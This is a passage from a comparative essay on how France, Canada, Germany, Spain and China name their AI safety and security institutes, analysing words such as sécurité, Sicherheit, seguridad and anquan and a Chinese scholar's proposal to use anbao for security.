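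All four subjects concern things people might do deliberately, and ANSSI says all the work aims to adapt the state's response to the risks AI poses to national security. The subjects overlap heavily with Britain's examples of security risks, so the two institutes had much in common by the end of 2026, although France had never changed its institute's name.

INESIA's work on public debate is an exception. It studies how chatbots handle contested political stories on national security grounds, though the subject is close to bias and freedom of speech, which Britain ruled out as a focus. An institute with "security" in its English name can therefore still study the subjects that Britain excluded.

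In February 2025 LNE put reliability and performance first in describing INESIA, and nearly two years later ANSSI put national security first. LNE is a testing laboratory and ANSSI is a cyber security agency, so they naturally emphasise different things, and the difference doesn't show that INESIA turned from safety to security. ANSSI also describes the institute's general purpose more broadly, as studying the behaviour of advanced AI, developing tests, helping to apply regulation and limiting large-scale risks, none of which requires an attacker.

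INESIA's plans for 2027 also mix safety and security. It intends to improve its evaluation methods and to follow the diagnosis of incidents, which could be accidents or attacks. It also wants French expertise in adversarial methods, in which testers try to make a system fail as an attacker would.

Other French organisations were using *sécurité* in a broad sense that autumn. In September Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from the French research information service LaLIST, says the programme evaluates the *sécurité* and *fiabilité* (reliability) of increasingly complex AI systems. The pairing suggests that *sécurité* doesn't automatically include reliability, but leaves unclear whether attackers are involved.

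Journalists also used the word. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), a news item about the December conference, calls France's field of expertise *la sécurité de l'IA* and INESIA an *institut national de surveillance*. Here *surveillance* means keeping watch on AI, but an English reader who left the word untranslated would think the institute spies on people.

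### Canada needs a name in two languages

Canada's federal government works in English and French, so it had to name its institute in both languages from the start. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched the institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's press release, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), gives the English name as the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, or CAISI. In the French version, from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada (2024), the name is *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, or ICSIA.

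The institute is part of the federal industry department and started with a budget of 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. CIFAR funds research by outside experts on its behalf. The National Research Council, a government research body, runs projects on government priorities, including cyber security.

Canadian officials could not have worked out the French name from a general rule, because federal bodies pair the English and French nouns in every possible way:

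| | *Sûreté* in French | *Sécurité* in French |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" in English | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (*Commission canadienne de sûreté nucléaire*) | Transportation Safety Board (*Bureau de la sécurité des transports*) |
| "Security" in English | Canadian Air Transport Security Authority (*Administration canadienne de la sûreté du transport aérien*) | Canadian Security Intelligence Service (*Service canadien du renseignement de sécurité*) |

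The names follow the customs of each field, much as in France. AI had no such custom, and the officials used the general word. *Sûreté* might also have had an unwanted association in Canada, since Quebec's provincial police force is the *Sûreté du Québec*.

The French press release uses *sécurité* for the noun "safety" almost throughout, but for the adjective "safe" it uses *sécuritaire* in the subtitle and *sûr* a little further down, both times describing the development of AI. In France *sécuritaire* usually describes tough policies on crime, so a reader there might misunderstand the subtitle. In Canada it is an everyday word for "safe". In the English version, the institute is meant to help Canada address "AI safety risks", while the French version omits "safety" and refers to Canada protecting itself against "the risks surrounding AI".

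### A minister's slip

The English press release uses two names for the institute. The minister is quoted as saying that "The Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security" will put Canada at the front of global efforts to use AI responsibly, while the headline and the rest of the text use "Safety". The French version of the quotation uses the official French name.

Somebody most likely wrote the minister's quotation in French and then translated it into English without checking the official name. Champagne is a French speaker from Quebec, and the mistaken name follows the word order of the French one quite closely. Other parts of the press release seem to have been translated from English into French. For example, "investigator-led research", meaning research that scientists propose themselves, becomes research *axées sur l'enquête*, "focused on the inquiry", which makes sense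 only as a mistranslation from English.

The slip shows how easily *sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* becomes "Artificial Intelligence Security" when a translator has only the French to work from. It does not show that the minister wanted a different kind of institute, since in the next sentence of the quotation he promises AI that is "safe, responsible, and trustworthy".

### Canada keeps "Safety"

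Canada kept "Safety" in its institute's name after Britain and the United States dropped the word from theirs. In September 2025, officials prepared a briefing for Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, in case members of Parliament asked about the institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) has the full English name in its title and suggests answering that ensuring safety is critical to public trust. The anticipated question is why Canada created the "Canadian Artificial Safety Institute", which leaves out "Intelligence" but keeps "Safety".

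The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute still had its old name on its website in July 2026, when it published a blog post on what AI evaluators should share. The site's contact address begins with "CAISI-ICSIA", so the French acronym had not changed either. The American institute shared the English acronym for more than a year, but not the French one.

Canada's institute has kept the word "Safety" in its name, but its work also covers crime. The institute says it studies the risks of AI-generated content, including impersonation and fraud, as well as systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". Canada thus treats fraud as part of AI safety, although the British government classes it as a security risk. In French, both countries' work on fraud could be called *sécurité de l'IA*.

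### One French word, two English ones

The official descriptions of the two institutes don't support a neat division in which France chose "Security" because INESIA deals with attackers and Canada chose "Safety" because its institute deals with accidents. When the Canadian government launched its institute, it gave three examples of how people might misuse AI: disinformation campaigns, breaches of cyber security and interference in elections. All three involve somebody who means harm, and they would fit easily into the programme of INESIA's conference two years later. Conversely, LNE's first mission for INESIA was to evaluate reliability and performance.

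The order in which people wrote the names explains more. Canada was joining a group of bodies already called AI Safety Institutes, so it put "Canadian" in front of the standard English name and translated the result into French, where *sécurité* was the obvious word. In France the French name came first, and anyone who needed an English version had to translate *sécurité*, which in government usually becomes "security".

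Champagne's quotation is useful evidence for this explanation because it concerns the Canadian institute, not INESIA. The mandate, budget and department were the same, but "Safety" became "Security", apparently when the name was translated from French to English. One slip can't prove a general rule, and Campus France's "evaluation and safety of AI" is a counterexample, because its translator also started from French but wrote "safety".

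The parent bodies probably reinforced the difference. Staff at ANSSI and the SGDSN see *sécurité* translated as "security" in their organisations' English names, so "Evaluation and Security" would look natural to them. Canada's institute belongs to an industry department with no such word in its name. Unlike Canada's institute, the French one is partly steered by a national security secretariat, as readers of its English name would rightly expect, even if the French name alone doesn't show this.

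France could have used "Safety" in INESIA's English name to match the other members of the network. LNE named that network correctly in the same text that called INESIA an institute for "Evaluation and Security", and apparently saw no contradiction. A French speaker may not see one either, because *sécurité* can mean both safety and security.

Canada could adopt the British change from "Safety" to "Security" more easily than almost any other country, because the English acronym would still be CAISI and the French name and acronym could stay the same. But French speakers would then see no sign of a change that English-speaking Canadians would notice at once, and they might reasonably ask what had changed.

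The change would be harder to show in French. Airport workers would take *sûreté* to mean protection against attack, while nuclear plant workers would take it to mean protection against accidents. The government would have to add a modifier, as ANSSI does when it describes INESIA's work, using *sécurité nationale* for the defence of the state and *cybersécurité* for the defence of computers.

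## Germany and Spain: Sicherheit, seguridad and the bodies responsible for AI

German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each cover both safety and security, and neither has an everyday alternative like French *sûreté*. They also mean certainty, so *mit Sicherheit* and *con seguridad* can mean "certainly". To distinguish safety from security, German speakers usually add another word before the noun to make a compound, while Spanish speakers add an adjective or phrase after it.

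| Field | German: accidents | German: attackers | Spanish: accidents | Spanish: attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *Sicherung* | *seguridad nuclear*, *seguridad tecnológica* | *seguridad física*, *protección física* |
| Aviation | *Flugsicherheit* | *Luftsicherheit* | *seguridad operacional* | *seguridad de la aviación* |
| Industry and computing | *Betriebssicherheit*, *funktionale Sicherheit* | *Informationssicherheit*, *Cybersicherheit* | *seguridad industrial*, *seguridad funcional* | *seguridad de la información*, *ciberseguridad* |

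Germany launched an institute in August 2026 whose English name contains both "Safety" and "Security". Spain already had an AI agency, whose name refers to supervision.

### How German compounds work

Some of the German terms are self-explanatory. *Informationssicherheit* is the security of information, and *Betriebssicherheit* is safety in operating a plant or machine. The *Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*, a federal ordinance on work equipment, covers things like lifts and pressure vessels. *Funktionale Sicherheit*, which appears in the German title of the engineering standard IEC 61508, means safety that depends on a control system working correctly. An example is a light barrier that stops a press when somebody reaches into it.

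German law defines *Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* through standards for the availability, integrity and confidentiality of information. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security by the same three properties, so the full German phrase refers to security rather than protection from physical accidents.

Both meanings can appear in one title without much confusion. A technical rule under the ordinance on work equipment is called *Cybersicherheit für sicherheitsrelevante Mess-, Steuer- und Regeleinrichtungen* ("cybersecurity for safety-related measuring and control devices"). *Cybersicherheit und Stellenentwicklung im Bereich IT-Sicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2025), an answer from the federal government to members of parliament, is about staff at the ministry responsible for the environment and *nukleare Sicherheit*. A translator would need "security" for *Cybersicherheit* and *IT-Sicherheit*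 but "safety" for *nukleare Sicherheit*.

Aviation terms are harder to interpret because their meanings depend on convention. The *Luftsicherheitsgesetz* is a 2005 law intended to protect civil aviation against attacks, especially hijacking, sabotage and terrorism. *Flugsicherheit* is about avoiding crashes, and appears in the German name of the EU's aviation safety agency. *Luft* means "air" and *Flug* means "flight", so a reader can't tell from the parts which compound concerns hijacking.

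German also has the noun *Sicherung*, from the verb *sichern*, "to make safe" or "to secure". In nuclear law it means protection against theft and sabotage, while *Sicherheit* means protection against accidents. The Atomic Energy Act requires operators to protect their plants against disruptive acts and other interference by third parties, and since 2021 its term for the overall plan for this has been *integriertes Sicherungs- und Schutzkonzept*.

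*Sicherung* would not make a good general word for security, however. *Flugsicherung* is air traffic control, which mainly keeps aircraft from colliding, *Datensicherung* means making backups, and *Sicherung* by itself can mean a fuse. An institute for *KI-Sicherung* (*KI* is German for AI) would puzzle most readers.

The compound *KI-Sicherheit* can mean either AI safety or AI security, because *KI* identifies the technology but not the kind of harm. In the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), which answers questions from the far-right party AfD, *KI-Sicherheitsforschung* refers to research on the risks of AI systems acting autonomously, which is called safety research in English. A computer security specialist could use the same word for research on model theft or poisoned training data.

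### An office that narrows the word

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the *Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (BSI), qualifies *Sicherheit* in its name with "in der Informationstechnik" ("in information technology"). Its English name is normally Federal Office for Information Security, but the BSI's English page *Artificial Intelligence* uses "Federal Office for Security in Information Technology", which is closer to the German. With either translation, readers are unlikely to think the agency handles the safety of physical equipment such as lifts.

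The BSI consistently uses compounds that keep this narrow meaning. The last slide of Kühn's talk *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* describes it as the federal *Cybersicherheitsbehörde* (cybersecurity authority), which shapes *Informationssicherheit* (information security). When parliament was considering a cybersecurity bill in 2025, the BSI asked for uniform *IT-Sicherheitsvorgaben* (IT security requirements) across the federal administration.

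AI makes this narrow meaning harder to keep, because it is used in products such as self-driving cars, which need to be both safe and secure. The BSI does basic research on AI and develops requirements and test methods for it. On its English page about this work, the BSI first notes that AI has spread to "safety-relevant fields such as autonomous driving", then gives its aim as making AI applications "secure".

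The adjective *sicher* is as broad as the noun *Sicherheit*, but it lacks the first half of a compound that can narrow the noun's meaning. Kühn's slides list the 2023 guidelines on "secure AI system development" under the title *Leitlinien für die Entwicklung sicherer KI-Systeme*, which is as ambiguous as the Korean title with *anjeonhan*.

### Germany founds an institute

In Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed an international statement supporting AI safety institutes, but it took more than two years to set up its own. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Security Council, a cabinet committee led by the chancellor, decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026. The government announced the launch in Berlin on 31 August.

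DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that worries about hacking with Claude Mythos had made the subject more urgent, and that the German government did not get access to the model at first. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) adds that Germans were debating whether criminals could use the model against the country's financial system.

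The institute has no building or legal form of its own yet. It started as a "virtual" body made up of staff from two agencies, the BSI and the *Bundesnetzagentur* (BNetzA), which regulates networks such as telecommunications and electricity. The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for it.

The government divided the work between the agencies roughly according to the English distinction between safety and security. The BSI deals with the "security" of advanced models and the BNetzA with their "safety". *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (invest-in.berlin, 2026) describes the two jobs as cybersecurity and safety "more broadly", so safety may include everything outside the BSI's remit. DPA explains the terms differently, defining AI security as protection against cyberattacks and AI safety as ensuring that models do not become dangerous for humanity.

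These explanations leave a gap between the two words. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose, that is a safety problem by almost any other definition, but it is neither a cyberattack nor a danger to humanity. It would fit "safety more broadly", but the published plans don't make clear that anyone at the institute would study it.

### One institute, many names

The institute's official name seems to be AISI Deutschland, with AISI short for "AI Safety and Security Institute". Like Japan, Germany therefore chose an English name when it could have used its own language. The acronym uses one S for both "Safety" and "Security", so a reader who sees only "AISI" could mistake the institute for the British one, under either its old or its new name.

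German newspapers mostly translated the name. Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) abbreviates artificial intelligence to *KI*, while Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) spells it out. Both use the single noun *Sicherheit* for safety and security. In a picture caption, Rhein-Zeitung explains that the institute will study how reliably an AI system works and how best to protect it from attack and misuse, which is roughly what "safety" and "security" mean in English.

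Readers of the technology news site heise saw *Sicherheit*, "Safety" and "Security" applied to one institute within a few lines. The headline of heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026) adds that Germany is catching up on "AI Safety", using the English term. Heise's Mastodon post about the article has the hashtag "Security", though the editors may simply use that hashtag for a section of the site.

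Organisations that had lobbied for the institute could not agree on an English word:

- KIRA, a non-profit centre on AI risks, asked for an AI Security Institute in an entry in parliament's lobby register that dates from March 2025, and gave threats to national security as a reason.
- The AI companies' association, in KI Bundesverband's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), asked for an "AI Safety" institute so that Germany would be prepared for cyberattacks that use AI.
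- OpenAI avoided English altogether in its entry, OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026).

The AI companies' association used "safety" where most English-speaking specialists would write "security". Its members may have been thinking of the older British name, or may have treated the two words as equivalent because both translate as *Sicherheit*. Academics had also used "Safety". CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a detailed concept for a "German AI Safety Institute" (DAISI), although two of the seven researchers behind it work at a centre for information security.

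Bitkom, the main association of digital companies, preferred "Security". Its press release the day after the council's decision used *Sicherheitsinstitut für Künstliche Intelligenz* in one sentence and "AI Security Institute" in the next (Bitkom, 2026). TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection bodies, also welcomed an "AI Security Institute" in a German text, although its members are best known for checking cars and machines for defects.

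The title of Bitkom's position paper that month, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), combines the English "AI Security" with the German "Institut". The paper also uses "AI Safety/Security". Its argument starts from AI's effects on national security and German sovereignty, and from the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, so "Security" suited Bitkom's aims.

Reporters writing in English had the same difficulty. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* has "Safety" in the headline and "AI Security Institute" in the first sentence. invest-in.berlin shortened the official name to "AI Safety Institute" in its headline, and Wählisch was still using "AI Security Institute" three days after the launch. Zinn (2026), writing for a German site aimed at foreign readers, avoided the problem by using "AI Institute" in a sub-heading.

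### Why both words?

The government does not seem to have explained its choice of English name. The most obvious reason is the division of work, since one agency covers safety and the other covers security. A name with only one of the words would appear to leave out half the founding staff and perhaps one of the two ministries.

By 2026 Britain had an institute for AI security, Canada and Japan had institutes for AI safety, and Germany wanted to work with such bodies abroad. Using both words in the name also meant that Germany didn't have to choose between them, although nobody in the government has given that as a reason.

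An earlier German example is the *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* uses both "safety" and "security" in the institute's English name, evidently because neither word was enough to cover its work on standards-compliant AI and cyber security.

Translators who don't render *Sicherheit* as both "safety" and "security" differ in which word they choose. According to *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks*, an English article on a company's website, the institute will help the government identify "safety-relevant risks" early. Pralle and colleagues write that it will pass "security-relevant findings" to business and civil society. The German adjective was very probably *sicherheitsrelevant* in both cases, but the two English versions would give readers different ideas of what the institute is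 looking for.

### A broad name for an unsettled job

The institute's scope is not clear from either its German or its English name. Pralle and colleagues call this the most consequential open question. They read the National Security Council's decision as mainly about the cybersecurity challenges posed by advanced models. The two founding agencies then covered both safety and security, and the digital ministry has promised to widen the range of subjects in a second phase. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of AI, which fall under neither sense of *Sicherheit*.

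Most German proposals would have the institute study loss of control over AI systems and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as cyberattacks. Loss of control received a lot of attention at the launch, where the government's motto was *KI muss kontrollierbar bleiben* ("AI must remain controllable") and the digital ministry pointed to recent incidents.

Industry associations want clear limits on what the German institute does, arguing that other authorities already deal with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. An unfair recruitment system would presumably fall to those authorities, so the institute may do as little on bias as the British one, despite having "Safety" in its name.

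Pralle and colleagues are more concerned about whether developers will trust the institute. The government says the institute is not a regulator, but both founding agencies are. The BNetzA has a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany, and the BSI has its own powers over information security. A company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to people whose colleagues could use the information against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, not confidential details about particular developers.

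They also propose turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, with its own law, so that it could pay more than the civil service. In July 2026 the government could not yet give details of the legal form. If parliament passes such a law, it will probably have to decide on a full German name, and *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* would let it do so without choosing between safety and security.

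### How Spanish modifiers work

In Spanish nuclear terms, a modifier after *seguridad* can distinguish safety from security, but not every modifier does. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses *seguridad tecnológica* for safety, as in its glossary, *Glosario de seguridad tecnológica del OIEA*, and *seguridad física* for security. In Spain, *seguridad nuclear* normally means safety, so the regulator, the *Consejo de Seguridad Nuclear*, is the Nuclear Safety Council in English. A 2011 Spanish decree on guarding nuclear sites and materials avoids *seguridad* in its title and uses *protección física* instead.

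The agency's Spanish guide to computer security at nuclear sites belongs to its series on *seguridad física nuclear*. "Physical" is not quite the right modifier here, because the term also covers hacking a reactor remotely. In an office, by contrast, *seguridad física* usually means locks and guards, as opposed to the protection of software.

In aviation, Spanish speakers add a modifier to *seguridad* when they mean safety. *Seguridad operacional*, "operational safety", is about preventing accidents, and a 2013 royal decree regulates a state programme with that name. The corresponding programme against hijacking and sabotage, the *Programa Nacional de Seguridad para la Aviación Civil*, uses *seguridad* without the modifier. Someone who knows only the general word could easily assume that this programme includes the safety programme.

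Spain's aviation regulator, the *Agencia Estatal de Seguridad Aérea*, covers both safety and security. Its Spanish name uses the single word *seguridad* for both, but in English it calls itself the Spanish Aviation Safety and Security Agency. The German government chose the same solution for its AI institute.

In Spanish, *seguridad* mostly means safety in industrial law and security in computing. Spain's Industry Act of 1992 defines the aim of *seguridad industrial* as preventing and limiting risks and protecting people, property and the environment against accidents. Protecting computers against attackers is now usually called *ciberseguridad*, but the rules for protecting public bodies' information systems have an older type of name, *Esquema Nacional de Seguridad*, which doesn't mention computing. Its English name, "National Security Framework", could be mistaken for a military plan.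 The Spanish name is clearer because *nacional* describes the framework (*esquema*), whereas national security would be *seguridad nacional*.

*Seguridad* can be ambiguous even with a modifier. Spain's food agency has *seguridad alimentaria* in its name, meaning that food is safe to eat, but the United Nations uses the same phrase for "food security", which means that people have enough to eat. German uses *Lebensmittelsicherheit* for the first meaning and *Ernährungssicherheit* for the second. Neither meaning has much to do with attackers, so the English word "security" does not reliably indicate protection against them.

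### Spain names its agency for supervision

Spain named its AI agency, the *Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial* (AESIA), for supervision rather than *seguridad*. Parliament provided for the agency in the budget law for 2022, and the government approved its statute in August 2023, a few months before Britain announced its AI Safety Institute. Spain therefore had no foreign name to copy, and it did not intend AESIA to be the same kind of body as the British institute.

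AESIA is mainly a regulator. Under its statute, it can inspect organisations, supervise how they apply the rules on AI, and impose penalties. It also gives advice and training. A draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025 would make AESIA responsible for enforcing much of the EU's AI Act and leave some subjects, such as biometric systems and banking, to other authorities.

*Seguridad* does appear in the budget law that forms the agency's legal basis. One of the agency's aims under the law was to reduce significant risks that AI systems pose to people's *seguridad y salud* (safety and health) and to their fundamental rights. The pairing with health makes the safety meaning fairly clear. But this was only one of several aims, and an agency named for *seguridad* might have seemed to neglect rights.

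The EU's vocabulary probably had more influence on the name. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed that each member state have a "national supervisory authority" for AI, in Spanish an *autoridad nacional de supervisión*. Spain named its agency later that year. The final AI Act does not use the term, but the agency's name has not changed.

There seems to have been no public argument about the name. Spanish cities argued over where to put the agency, and A Coruña beat Granada, Zaragoza and others in December 2022. The German debate was also about location, with Saarland and Bavaria campaigning for the new institute and members of parliament proposing Dresden and Darmstadt.

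*Supervisión* describes what the agency does, whereas *seguridad* would have described its goal. A company that receives a letter from AESIA can guess that the sender is a regulator. The name *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* doesn't indicate whether the institute is a regulator, which is a disadvantage because it needs developers to believe that it isn't.

The S in AESA, Spain's aviation agency, and AESAN, its food agency, stands for *Seguridad*. A Spaniard who had seen only the acronym AESIA might well guess that its S does too, but it stands for *Supervisión*.

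### Latin America

As of late 2026, no Spanish-speaking country in Latin America seems to have founded a national institute for AI *seguridad*, so there is no official English title to compare with the German one. Some governments have used related names for other purposes.

In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry created the *Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad*, the "Unit for Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security". Its job is to help the police use AI, for instance to search social media, recognise faces in camera footage and predict crimes from past records. Human rights groups objected to the risk of mass surveillance. The unit doesn't test whether AI is safe, and some of its methods are uses of AI that worry safety researchers.

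The meaning of this name depends on its preposition. *Seguridad de la inteligencia artificial* would concern risks from AI or attacks on it, while AI applied *a la seguridad* is a tool for the police. A search for official bodies with both *inteligencia artificial* and *seguridad* in their names would return the Argentine unit but not AESIA.

Chile's *Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad*, which began work in 2025, has a more precise name. Like the BSI, it covers attacks on computer systems, and AI matters to it mainly for that reason.

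### What a British-style change would require

As in French, Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" would not show in German or Spanish without an added modifier. A German government, for example, could replace "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's English name without changing either *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* or the acronym AISI.

The obvious modifiers are too narrow for the British list of risks. *Cybersicherheit* and *ciberseguridad* leave out biological weapons. *Nationale Sicherheit* and *seguridad nacional* would include those weapons but would be odd terms for ordinary fraud. The English word "security" is vague enough to cover the whole list.

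In 2014 Spain renamed its *Instituto Nacional de Tecnologías de la Comunicación* the *Instituto Nacional de Ciberseguridad*. The old name referred to communication technologies, but the institute had come to specialise in protecting computer systems. The new name made this clear to Spanish readers because *ciber-* ruled out the other meanings of *seguridad*.

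## China: anquan and the proposal to give security its own word

The general Chinese word for protection from harm, *anquan* (安全), has the same two characters as Japanese *anzen* and Korean *anjeon*. Japanese engineers can use the loanword *sekyuriti* for protection against attackers, and Koreans can use *boan*. Chinese engineers don't usually switch words in this way. They use *anquan* for work on both brakes and passwords, and readers have to tell which is meant by the word in front.

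| Term | Script | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan* | 安全 | safety or security |
| *gongneng anquan* | 功能安全 | functional safety |
| *xinxi anquan* | 信息安全 | information security |
| *wangluo anquan* | 网络安全 | cybersecurity |
| *guojia anquan* | 国家安全 | national security |
| *anbao* | 安保 | security, in the sense of guarding people and places |

### Anquan in standards and politics

China's national standards use most of these compounds in their titles. *Gongneng anquan* appears in the Chinese counterparts of IEC 61508 and of ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars. Another car standard covers *yuqi gongneng anquan*, "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian at dusk. *Xinxi anquan* and *wangluo anquan* are mainly about attackers, and the two terms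 are not sharply distinguished. Zhao points to three standards for connected and electric cars that have *xinxi anquan* in their Chinese titles but "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

The compounds work well for narrow fields but poorly for safety and security in general. *Gongneng anquan* is too narrow for safety as a whole, and *xitong anquan* can mean either "system safety" or "system security". Neither *xinxi anquan* nor *wangluo anquan* clearly covers the guards at a data centre or a supplier who tampers with parts.

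*Anquan* is also a political word. Balancing development and *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Translators usually write "security" in that context, even in documents about AI safety. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, uses *anquan* three times in the opening sentence on principles in the Chinese text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The sentence calls for a shared vision of *anquan*, equal weight for development and *anquan*, and the prevention of AI *anquan* risks. The committee's English version of these principles, in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), translates the first two as "security" and the last as "safety".

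### A separate word for security

Xingyu Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, published his proposal in May 2026 in Chinese, followed by an English version. He begins with the British renaming, which he cites as proof that the two English words are not interchangeable. Even in the Chinese version, he leaves "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" in English. The ordinary Chinese translation of both names is *rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*.

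Research terms have the same problem. "Security-informed safety", an approach in which engineers take attacks into account when they argue that a system is safe, becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". "Safety-security co-assurance" becomes "*anquan*-*anquan* co-assurance".

Zhao wants Chinese researchers and engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. AI safety would remain *rengong zhineng anquan*, and AI security would become *rengong zhineng anbao*. *Anbao* is already in use, for example in the joint *anbao* mechanism that the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and an association of Chinese companies there have to protect people and projects. Zhao also considered *anfang* and *baomixing*, but *anfang* makes people think of burglar alarms and cameras, and *baomixing* means only confidentiality.

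*Anbao* shares its characters with the Korean word *anbo*, national security, which Korea's government assigns largely to its intelligence service. Zhao means something much broader by *anbao*, so translators between the two languages would have to be careful.

Zhao would leave the names of laws, standards and institutions alone, including that of his own school, which has *wangluo anquan* in its Chinese name. An author would write the official *xinxi anquan* once, explain that *xinxi anbao* will replace it in the rest of the paper, and then use the new term. Papers about attacks would not use *anquan* by itself in their titles or keywords, while newspapers could keep their current usage. Zhao also suggests that authors cite his article instead of repeating the argument, which would spread the term and add to his citations.

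### The car and the missing threat model

Zhao's main example is a self-driving car whose safety argument fails when a forged software update gets past the signature check. The makers' argument is a safety case, which connects a claim to evidence. Their evidence is a hazard analysis, which lists dangerous situations and how the car handles each. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might fail.

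The forged update is a defeater. The hazard analysis may miss it even if its authors did everything their method requires, because they started from failures and not from people who want to cause them. To answer the objection, the makers would need three further things:

- a threat model, which describes who might attack the car and how;
- evidence that the signature check works;
- controls on the suppliers who write and deliver the software.

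Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough enough. He thinks they could still see the difference between safety and security but would be less likely to raise it.

This could happen, but the word probably matters less than he suggests. Once somebody has described the forged update, any competent reviewer will see that it involves an attacker. A separate word would help most earlier, before anybody has thought of the attack, because an empty *anbao* section on a form might prompt someone to think of it.

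English-speaking engineers also forget about attackers. Zhao cites the English slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" and British guidance that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. Engineers would hardly need these reminders if having separate words for safety and security were enough. He also cites Johnson and Kelly, two researchers on safety cases, who blame differences in processes, information and professional philosophy as well as language.

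### Three objections

Zhao thinks the strongest objection is that usage is already fixed in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. He replies that nobody has to change the old names, since new papers and courses can use the new word beside them, and that the new word will disappear if people don't find it useful. He adds that the old usage makes change more urgent, because the ambiguity gets into databases and checklists, where context can't resolve it.

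These replies conflict. If the ambiguity does the most damage in databases and checklists, a proposal that keeps official names will do little about it for years. In the meantime, the field would have two terms, and a search for *wangluo anbao* would miss nearly everything written about *wangluo anquan*. The first reply is still a good defence of trying the word, since a few papers with an extra term would do little harm.

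Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like computing. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and that the association with public protection is useful now that hackers can attack cars and factories. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because *anbao* has to displace a word that every Chinese programmer already uses. *Rengong zhineng anbao* could also easily be misread as AI that guards a building, much as the name of Argentina's police unit refers to AI used for security.

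The last objection is that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao replies that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine, and doctors still need a word for each. This is his best answer, since nobody can study how an attack leads to an accident without distinguishing the two. But a new word would not settle the hard cases. He puts "foreseeable misuse" under safety and "misuse" under security, so a chatbot helping a fraudster could come under either.

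Zhao neither counts such mistakes nor reports a real review that went wrong because of the shared word, but an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups of Chinese engineers different versions of the same safety case, one using *anquan* throughout and the other using both words, and count how many in each group ask for a threat model.

Some Chinese researchers prefer to keep safety and security together. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, evidently think the broad scope of *anquan* is worth reproducing in English. They write "security & safety", shorten it to "SS", and propose three new disciplines for AI on that basis. One would study the SS problems of AI systems themselves, another the use of AI to improve SS in other fields, and the third the new risks that AI creates.

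### English names for one Chinese word

Chinese organisations that publish in English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they have not chosen consistently.

| Chinese name | Literal translation | English name chosen in China |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI *anquan* governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services | Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service |
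| 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 | China AI development and *anquan* research network | China AI Safety and Development Association |

The framework is official guidance without legal force. TC260 released the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. The third came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") reports. *Anquan* appears twice in the Chinese text on the third version's bilingual cover, and is translated as "Safety" in the title and "security" in the committee's name, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity.

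TC260 kept "Safety" in the title after Britain dropped the word. The English contents list of the third version uses "safety" wherever the Chinese list has *anquan*. The translators were less consistent with other words, such as *yansheng*, which describes risks that follow from the use of AI. They translated it as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

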